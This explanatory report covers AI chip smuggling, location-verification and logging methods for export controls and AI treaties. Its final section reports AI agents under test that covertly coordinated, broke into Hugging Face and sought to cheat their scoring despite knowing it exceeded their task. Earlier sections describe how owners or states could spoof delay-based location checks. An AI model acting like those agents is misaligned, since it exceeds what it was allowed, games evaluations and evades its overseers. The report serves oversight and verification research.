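In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They allege that workers repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

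The servers were already in China when the Commerce Department came to inspect them in December, so Sun and another broker had allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they put on the dummies. Avellar and Grunewald recount from the indictment that one defendant posed as an assistant from the warehouse's law firm. The defendants allegedly also tried to deceive Super Micro's own auditors (UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

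Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and obstruction of justice. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior management did not know of the scheme.

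If the allegations are true, an inspector should not treat a sticker as evidence that a chip is present. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for tampered labels, check that the equipment works and verify the identity of everyone they meet. Better still, the inspector could switch on chips and request attestations, which dummies cannot produce. This takes longer than reading labels, so she might read many labels but test only a sample of the chips.

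She should also give as little notice as possible. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US Congress cites earlier reporting that smugglers who heard of an upcoming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. In the Super Micro case, the servers had left about seven months before the inspectors arrived.

The servers' power needs might have raised suspicions before anyone shipped them. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that OBON's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. An Nvidia spokesperson rejects this kind of reasoning in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, saying that a start-up's growth plan is an opportunity and no "red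 flag". Companies do order chips before their buildings are ready, but an inspector could ask where the building will be and who has agreed to supply the power, and come back on the date when the machines should be running.

### Video and return requests

Monitoring a site by video costs less than visiting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. For data centres, Avellar and Grunewald propose that every camera be authenticated by a key stored in its hardware and be visible to another camera. They also suggest tours in which an auditor directs an employee carrying a camera. Because AI can now generate convincing live video, the auditor would make unpredictable requests, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code.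 These requests help show that the video is live, but a dummy server would still look much like a real one.

In a return request, the owner sends the chip to the inspector instead. BIS would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there would check it and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. The staff would need training to spot a replica, or a different chip marked with the right serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

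They argue that the short deadline helps confirm that the chip was already in the country. This is less convincing in Southeast Asia, which is only a few hours by air from southern China. A smuggler who still controlled the chip could fetch it in time. But he would have to take it out of a working server and get it across two borders for each request, and he couldn't do it at all if the buyer in China refused to give it back.

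The deadline would be even less useful in an AI agreement. An export-control officer wants to know whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but a verifier wants to know whether it is in the declared data centre or a secret one, and both could be in the same city. The method would work for the verifier only if someone waited at the declared site and collected the chip within minutes.

### How many chips to check

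Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips on its list and 500, or 5%, are somewhere else. By the formula for random checks, an inspector who tests 59 chips has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If she mistakes four out of five dummies for real chips, her chance of detecting a missing chip falls to 45%, and she would need 299 checks to get back to 95%. If the dummies are so good that she never spots one, no number of checks will help.

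Checking 59 chips can show her that some are missing, but gives only a rough estimate of how many. If 3 of the 59 are missing, the best estimate is that 5% of all the chips are gone, but the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 14%, or 100 to 1,400 chips. A failed check should therefore lead to a full count.

Avellar and Grunewald say that return requests would add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace because of faults. A data centre with 10,000 chips normally replaces about 45 a year, so 59 requests would more than double that number. Their claim holds if BIS draws its sample from a large region, because owners of a million chips replace about 4,500 a year, and 59 more would hardly matter. But 5% of a million is 50,000 chips, and 59 requests would probably catch only diversion on about that scale. To have the same chance of noticing that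 500 chips were missing from the whole region, BIS would need about 6,000 requests.

Diversion on that scale may already have happened. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. If the other 50,000 were missing, seven random requests would have had a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, without saying how many the warehouses held. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but Grunewald notes that two of them told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. A chip registry would have given the auditors an address for each chip before they set out, though it would not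 have settled whether anyone smuggled the chips.

### How many chips have reached China

The best-known estimate, from CNAS, is that around 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. This is the median result of a computer simulation that CNAS ran thousands of times with different guesses about two smuggling routes: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk. CNAS took the inputs from press reports where it could. The results ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and CNAS warns that the median is not a sum of confirmed cases.

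Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its central estimate for the number of individual chips is lower, at 466,000, because many were newer and faster than an H100. Epoch AI used two methods. The first added up the known allegations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false claims and undiscovered cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

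The two results are reassuringly close, but they are not fully independent. The second method borrows from the CNAS model, and some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence. The first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, for which Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. It also depends on two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversions. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips, as it said after Epoch AI published its estimate, the list's total would fall by about 40%.

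Other estimates are higher or lower. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of banned Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware divides this by the power each chip draws to get 1.5 million chips if all were B200s, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. SemiAnalysis has not explained its method, and the real number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include power for the rest of the server and its cooling.

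Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson says that recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of its controlled products. This may well be true, since by Epoch AI's count the servers in the Super Micro case held about 80,000 chips, or 0.4% of the roughly 20 million in the world. But court cases cover only smugglers who were caught, so these figures are a minimum for the total smuggled.

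With an uncertainty of more than a million H100-equivalents, a verifier could not tell at the start of an agreement whether a declaration from China was missing a few chips or most of them. Some undeclared chips may still be detected. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 banned B300s in China Telecom's network because the software that monitored them was reachable from outside. With a registry, a verifier could use the serial number of such a chip to identify the last company that admitted owning it.

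### Inspectors, inventories and informers

BIS has little money for this work. Its whole budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote in 2025, and CNAS calculated that smugglers in three reported cases probably made over twice the agency's annual enforcement budget. The White House asked for $313 million for 2026 and $450 million for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger sum would leave a gap. They propose that private auditors, accredited by BIS, do many of the checks. No such accreditation exists yet, and dummy servers can fool auditors as easily as officials.

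BIS could also require more owners to keep track of their own chips. Foreign data centres that it has approved in advance, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report to it twice a year. The general record-keeping rules do not require such logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the duty to other owners, which would give inspectors a list to check. However, reports every six months may be too infrequent if smugglers can move $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks.

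The other cheap source of information is the smugglers' own staff. A scheme with thousands of dummy servers needs brokers, packers, drivers and warehouse workers, and any of them could report it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill by the Republican senator Mike Rounds and the Democrat Mark Warner, would pay them to do so. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants would get 10 to 30% of the fines BIS collects from their tips. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not punish staff for reporting. CNAS thinks several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, which would mean a reward of at least $20 million per case.

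A reward that large could well tempt an employee of a reseller in Singapore. It would be less useful against a government that breaks an AI agreement, because the informant would probably have to flee the country before claiming the money.

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. A House committee had already approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. But WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk", which means the House has received it but hasn't voted on it or sent it to a committee. The bill will lapse if the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

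## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Visits, video tours and return requests all need people to find and handle the chips. A cheaper check is to time a chip's reply to a message, since no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second, it can't be in China. Avellar and Grunewald call this method novel, and it is the only one of their six location checks that they rate both highly effective and not invasive.

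### How the check works

The fullest description is in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.) The check has five steps:

1. The verifier sets up a server at a known place.
2. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with the secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
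4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against that chip's public key.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare answers in advance. The signature prevents another machine near the server from answering in the chip's place. Such a machine could only forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the reply, which would take as long as a direct answer from the chip.

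If the signal travels at speed $v$ and the round trip takes time $t$, the distance $d$ to the chip is

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}.$$

The delay is halved because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, or 200 km a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that limit, even if the chip spent it signing its reply.

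A fast answer shows that the chip is near, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm and Munich and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. Between Seoul and Shanghai, which are less than 1,000 km apart, IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 ms. For that delay, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. Since detours and congestion only add time, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest answer.

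GPS would be far more accurate than signal delay, to within about 3 metres in good conditions. But its signals may not reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

### Which countries the check can rule out

The signal delay shows that a chip is outside China only if the distance limit it sets is shorter than the distance from the server to the nearest Chinese territory. The table gives this approximate straight-line distance for five Asian cities, along with the longest round-trip time that would still rule China out. The last column allows for an owner with a link faster than fibre, such as radio, which travels at nearly 300,000 km a second.

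| Server in | Nearest Chinese province | Distance | Longest round trip, fibre | Longest round trip, radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Tokyo | Jilin | 1,100 km | 11 ms | 7.3 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan | 830 km | 8.3 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Seoul | Liaoning | 350 km | 3.5 ms | 2.3 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi | 130 km | 1.3 ms | 0.9 ms |

Malaysia is an easy case because Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km from Singapore. A signal on a direct fibre would take 3 ms there and back, and even on a route three times as long, the reply would arrive well within 20 ms. The delay would not show whether the chip was in Kuala Lumpur, in Singapore or on Sumatra, but an export-control officer may not need that precision.

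Checking a chip's location in Vietnam is much harder, because the server would have to be in or near the same city as the chip, and the signal's journey and the signing together could take no more than 1.3 ms. IAPS expects several servers to be enough for all of North America, but one server in East Asia might cover only a single city or its surroundings.

The radio column is safer to use because no signal can travel faster than light, but it makes more honest owners fail the check. Based on experiments with real response times, IAPS expects that chips close to a server would often respond too slowly to pass, perhaps more than half the time.

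Locating a chip to within hundreds of kilometres is too coarse for an AI agreement, since a secret data centre could be across town from the declared one. IAPS thinks that placing many servers around a city could perhaps make it possible to verify which data centre a chip is in. At that scale, the verifier would also have to know the shortest time the chip can take to sign and subtract it from the measured delay.

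### How an owner could cheat

An owner can easily slow a chip's answers, for example by sending them by a longer route. This enlarges the area where the chip might be, but it can't make a chip in China seem close to Singapore. IAPS therefore suggests that the verifier treat a chip's location as unproven if its answer arrives after a fixed time limit.

Slowing the answers helps a cheater more when the verifier tries to pinpoint the chip by combining measurements from several servers. With well-placed servers, recent methods have a median error below 10 km. But they use delay to estimate the distance itself, so a cheater can shift the result by delaying the answers to some servers by the right amounts. IAPS cites an experiment in which such attacks moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection.

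The owner could also speed up the answers by renting a private optical fibre, which avoids the congestion and detours of the internet. This could fool a verifier who had assumed ordinary internet speeds, but it would not beat the limits in the table, because light travels no faster in a private fibre than in a public one. IAPS estimates that a private fibre between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

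The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's key. A computer beside the server could then use the key to pass every test while the chip worked in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by hardware characteristics instead of by a key. In small-scale tests, the method recognised the same chip again with up to 100% accuracy.

### Chips that do not answer

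A chip can respond only when it is switched on and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method therefore misses any diversion between export and installation, when chips are in crates and warehouses. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be broken, under repair or waiting for a building to get electricity. The verifier needs a chip registry to know which chips should be responding.

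The location check also needs a deadline. One could have helped in the Super Micro case, where the servers had allegedly left for China about seven months before the inspectors came. If every chip had been required to respond from near its declared address within 30 days of delivery, officials would have had a list of chips that had not responded by the summer of 2025. The buyer could have claimed that its data centre wasn't ready, but officials would then have had a reason to inspect it.

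Most chips already smuggled into China would also not respond, because their owners have no reason to install the software. The check can narrow the search for these chips only by ruling out the chips that do respond.

### The prototype, Nvidia's software and the cost

According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version of this check already works on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service. A verifier might be able to rent servers instead of building a network.

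The estimated costs of the firmware and servers are low. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the chip's built-in software, would cost under $1 million. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Spread over the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, even the higher figure is about 60 cents a chip each year. These estimates don't include the investigators who would follow up on chips that don't respond, and they would probably cost much more.

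Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location software, an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to TechInformed, the software estimates location partly from the time it takes to communicate with servers run by Nvidia.

The product, called Fleet Intelligence, has been available since May 2026 and is free for owners and renters of data-centre chips, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). It mainly helps operators monitor their chips' use, temperature, power consumption and faults. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with Hopper chips (which include the H100) and with the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.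 Only the newer two have the cryptographic attestation, so the software gives weaker evidence of an H100's identity.

Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it. In November Nvidia began to require the software from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official partners, though it still doesn't automatically receive every customer's location data (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

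Nvidia says the software now covers more than 100,000 chips. That is only about 0.5% of the world's AI chips, though the number should grow under the new rule. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia also has not given a starting date or explained exactly how it will establish a chip's location during a government audit.

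### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of location check for exported AI chips. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the Senate bill as covering two export categories of high-performance AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

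The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged the three men in the Super Micro case. Accounts differ on how much the bill requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which describes location verification as mandatory. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that companies would not have to add tracking technology and that some existing security practices would count. The Commerce Secretary could also waive parts of the rules to protect American competitiveness.

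Both accounts may be right. Avellar and Grunewald quote the bill as requiring location verification by techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. According to a commentary in the Washington Examiner, physical checks count as well as software. If so, an exporter could perhaps comply by sending inspectors instead of measuring signal delays.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it as of November (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, The Korea Times, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the pressure to a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia had struggled to count. The Commerce Department blacklisted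 Megaspeed on 23 November.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed from lawmakers to keep the bill in the final defence package. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the choice of method would remain open.

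### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia did not endorse the act in 2025, and its slogan at the time was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia feared that foreign customers would stop trusting its chips. In a letter to Congress that July, American trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility study first. Other critics worried that customers would turn to Huawei.

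China had similar suspicions. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Transformer suggests that the American bill had added to such concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors.

The check reveals roughly how far a chip is from the server, and nothing about the data on the chip. IAPS argues that the method would not allow invasive, one-sided monitoring, because it gives owners a way to prove a claim about their own chips.

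The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one later. IAPS itself lists disabling or slowing chips in forbidden places among the possible future uses of location checks. A Chinese buyer might reasonably accept that measuring delays is harmless and still worry that such controls will follow.

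The buyer also has to trust software that he can't fully inspect. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install on their servers, and Jacobs notes that customers can audit it. But this code doesn't show what the firmware inside the chip does.

It has become harder to argue that tracking may be infeasible. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain the necessary key. IAPS estimates that introducing the check could take as little as six months, whereas a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. Nvidia, whose industry group had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, now requires it of foreign neoclouds. The fear of losing customers to Huawei is a more serious objection to a purely American law, but it would matter much less under an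 agreement that applied the same check to Huawei's chips.

### If rival states ran the servers

In Nvidia's scheme, one company makes the chips, installs the keys, writes the software and runs the servers. The US government can accept this because Nvidia is subject to American law. But China and the United States would each be unlikely to trust the other's chipmakers, such as Nvidia and Huawei, to report where chips are. IAPS counts treaty verification among the hardest cases, in which a cheater has large resources and doesn't mind being discovered. It calls for "provably secure" hardware or software in these cases, a higher standard than it sets for export controls on large companies.

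Each state would want its own servers close to the other's chips. For Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, the nearest foreign capital is Ulaanbaatar, about 900 km away. An American server there could at best show that a chip was within 900 km of Ulaanbaatar, and a secret data centre elsewhere in Inner Mongolia could pass the same test.

A server at Horinger would give a much tighter limit, but Chinese agents could gain access to it. The chip's signature proves which chip answered, but only the server's clock measures how long the answer took, so anyone who controls the clock can make a distant chip look close. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the servers shifted a machine's apparent location by about 700 km.

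The state that runs the server could also cheat by inventing slow answers to accuse its rival. To guard against this, both states could keep a sealed server at each site and compare their timings. If only one server recorded slow answers, inspectors would visit the site. An international agency that had to decide between conflicting measurements could borrow from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol that combines signed delay measurements and aims to give the right location even when many participants are dishonest. The protocol is meant for blockchain networks, where people can earn money by faking their location. Two rival states would be harder to handle, since each might distrust half of the servers.

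Even with honest servers, the check would fail if the keys were compromised from the start. A factory that installs a key in a chip could keep a copy and put it in a second device near the server. Nvidia has little reason to do this for smugglers, but a Chinese or American chip maker might do it for its own government.

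## What AI systems log today and how long the logs are kept

A chip in its declared building may still be training a forbidden model, so a verifier also needs records of what the chip did. Operators already keep many such records for purposes such as billing customers, tracing faults and restarting crashed training runs.

### From the chip's counters to an agent's actions

| Record | What one entry contains | Who keeps it | Treaty question it bears on |
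|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counters | Operations, memory accesses, data exchanged and power drawn | Data-centre operator | How much compute did this chip perform? |
| Job-scheduler and billing records | User or customer, type and number of chips, start and end times | Data-centre operator or cloud company | How much compute did each customer have? |
| Training records | Code version, settings, data used, error rate, saved weights | Developer | Which model did the chips produce, and how? |
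| Model inputs and outputs | Time, account, model version, prompt and answer | Company that runs the model for users | What did people use the model for? |
| Agent transcripts | Instructions, reasoning, each command and its result | Company that runs the agent | What did the AI system do, and on whose orders? |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that an H100 already counts its FLOP, its instructions and the data it exchanges with other chips. Engineers use these counters to find out why a program is slow. Comparing readings taken at noon and one o'clock shows how much work the chip did in that hour, but not which program it ran. Because the counters are accessible through the chip's firmware, Ansari considers them the weakest of three proposed ways to meter a chip whose owner wants to cheat.

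The log of a job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, might record that a user had 2,048 H100s from 3 March to 2 April. In those 30 days the chips could have performed at most 5.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2 × 10²⁴ at a realistic 40% of full speed. The lower figure is twice the size at which the draft agreement would ban a training run. However, a weather simulation on the same chips would leave an almost identical entry.

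Cloud companies also record power use and network traffic, which can help distinguish the two. Ansari cites software that used such measurements to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work, and it becomes less accurate when a training run is spread over several providers. Under one proposal, each cloud company would add up a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could stay below the threshold by splitting the work among providers, so somebody would have to combine their records, and even the combined records would omit chips in a company's own building.

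A verifier needs the developer's training records to learn which model a training run produced. Baker and colleagues note that most rules on AI lead to the same task of identifying the models, data and code so that someone can test them. Developers regularly save copies of the weights during training so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, one copy takes up 2 terabytes, and hourly copies over 90 days take up about 4,300 terabytes. Developers therefore have good reason to delete most of the copies, even though a verifier might want them later.

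Prompts and answers take up much less space. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, about four characters in English) produces about 4 terabytes of text daily, or 730 terabytes in six months. These logs could show that a company offered a model to the public before the required safety tests, but they would contain no information about a copy of the model running on someone else's servers.

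An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by issuing commands, such as to run a program or open a web page. Its transcript is the most detailed of the five records, but it can still omit important information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs of inputs, outputs, commands and errors are insufficient where people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, a log may record that an officer clicked "approve" but not whether he had time to read what he approved. A verifier would face this problem if an agreement required a human to approve certain military uses of AI.

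### Entries that never reach the disk

A log can lose entries even if nobody cheats. Software often holds a new entry in memory for a moment before saving it to disk, and a crash in that moment erases it. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured the overhead of preventing this. His prototype decides whether a request to an AI system complies with a policy, and logs the decision. Each record contains a hash of the request, the policy's identity, the decision and a sequence number, but not the prompt.

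On one Apple computer, the prototype handled about 27,000 requests a second when it didn't wait for the disk to save log entries, and about 240 when it did. Waiting raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. A verifier could probably accept the faster method for a training run that lasts months, since losing a few seconds of entries would hardly change the total. The faster method would be riskier for an agent, which can do serious damage with one command.

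The sequence numbers reveal gaps in the saved records, but a request that bypasses the logging software gets no number and so leaves no gap. The prototype also doesn't check the model name, user or time that the caller supplies, so an operator could run a forbidden model under the name of a permitted one.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended this year. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. One group of high-risk systems, listed in Annex III, covers sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking, policing, asylum decisions and the operation of power and water supplies. The other group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, toys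 and medical devices.

The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and help monitor its operation. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Providers of other systems have considerable freedom to decide which events to record.

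Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A hospital that runs a diagnostic system on its own computers would therefore have to keep the logs itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks and other financial institutions must keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

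None of these duties applies yet. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start date for the Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate obligations under the Act, and a voluntary EU code of practice explains how to meet them. Developers who follow the code document each model, including an estimate of its training compute, and keep records of serious incidents. California's SB 53 lets developers of the largest models black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish, provided they keep the full text for five years.

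| Rule | What must be kept | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Documentation of general-purpose models | 10 years | August 2025 |
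| EU code of practice | Records of serious incidents | 5 years | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Unredacted text of published safety documents | 5 years | January 2026 |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on safety plans and incident reports, as California's law does. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. These reports could alert verifiers to a problem, but verifiers would need the underlying logs to check the reports.

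Companies also lack a settled technical format for logs. The planned international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide to record-keeping to help companies until the EU approves harmonised standards.

### What these laws leave out

The European rules serve domestic supervision and should help a national authority find out, for example, why a hiring system rejected certain applicants. An AI agreement would focus more on training runs and military systems, and the Act largely excludes both. Under Article 2, it does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, and research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A laboratory could therefore train a very large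 model and use it internally for research, and Article 12 would not require it to log the work.

For the systems that the Act does cover, a treaty verifier would still lack:

- a right to see the logs, since the Act gives access to European authorities and not to a rival state or an international agency;
- a link between each log entry and the chips that did the work, without which she can't add up the entries and compare them with the chip registry;
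- a commitment made at the time, such as a hash handed to an outsider, to prevent the operator from rewriting the log later;
- enough time, because six months may be shorter than a training run and the investigation that follows it.

Reported compute figures have a similar weakness. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' reports about themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A verifier could treat the figure in a model's documentation as a declaration, but would need the scheduler's records and the chip count to test it.

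### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine its records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is a rare public test of how much outsiders can learn from a developer's logs.

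The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. The main records they received were a copy of the agents' message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI employees. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

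Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, too long for the researchers to read themselves. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or about 36 working years for all of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in free credit from OpenAI. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis but made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues concede that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

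Wijk and colleagues were still able to establish from the logs that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning indicated that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. A scheduler's record of the same chips would have shown only that a test was running.

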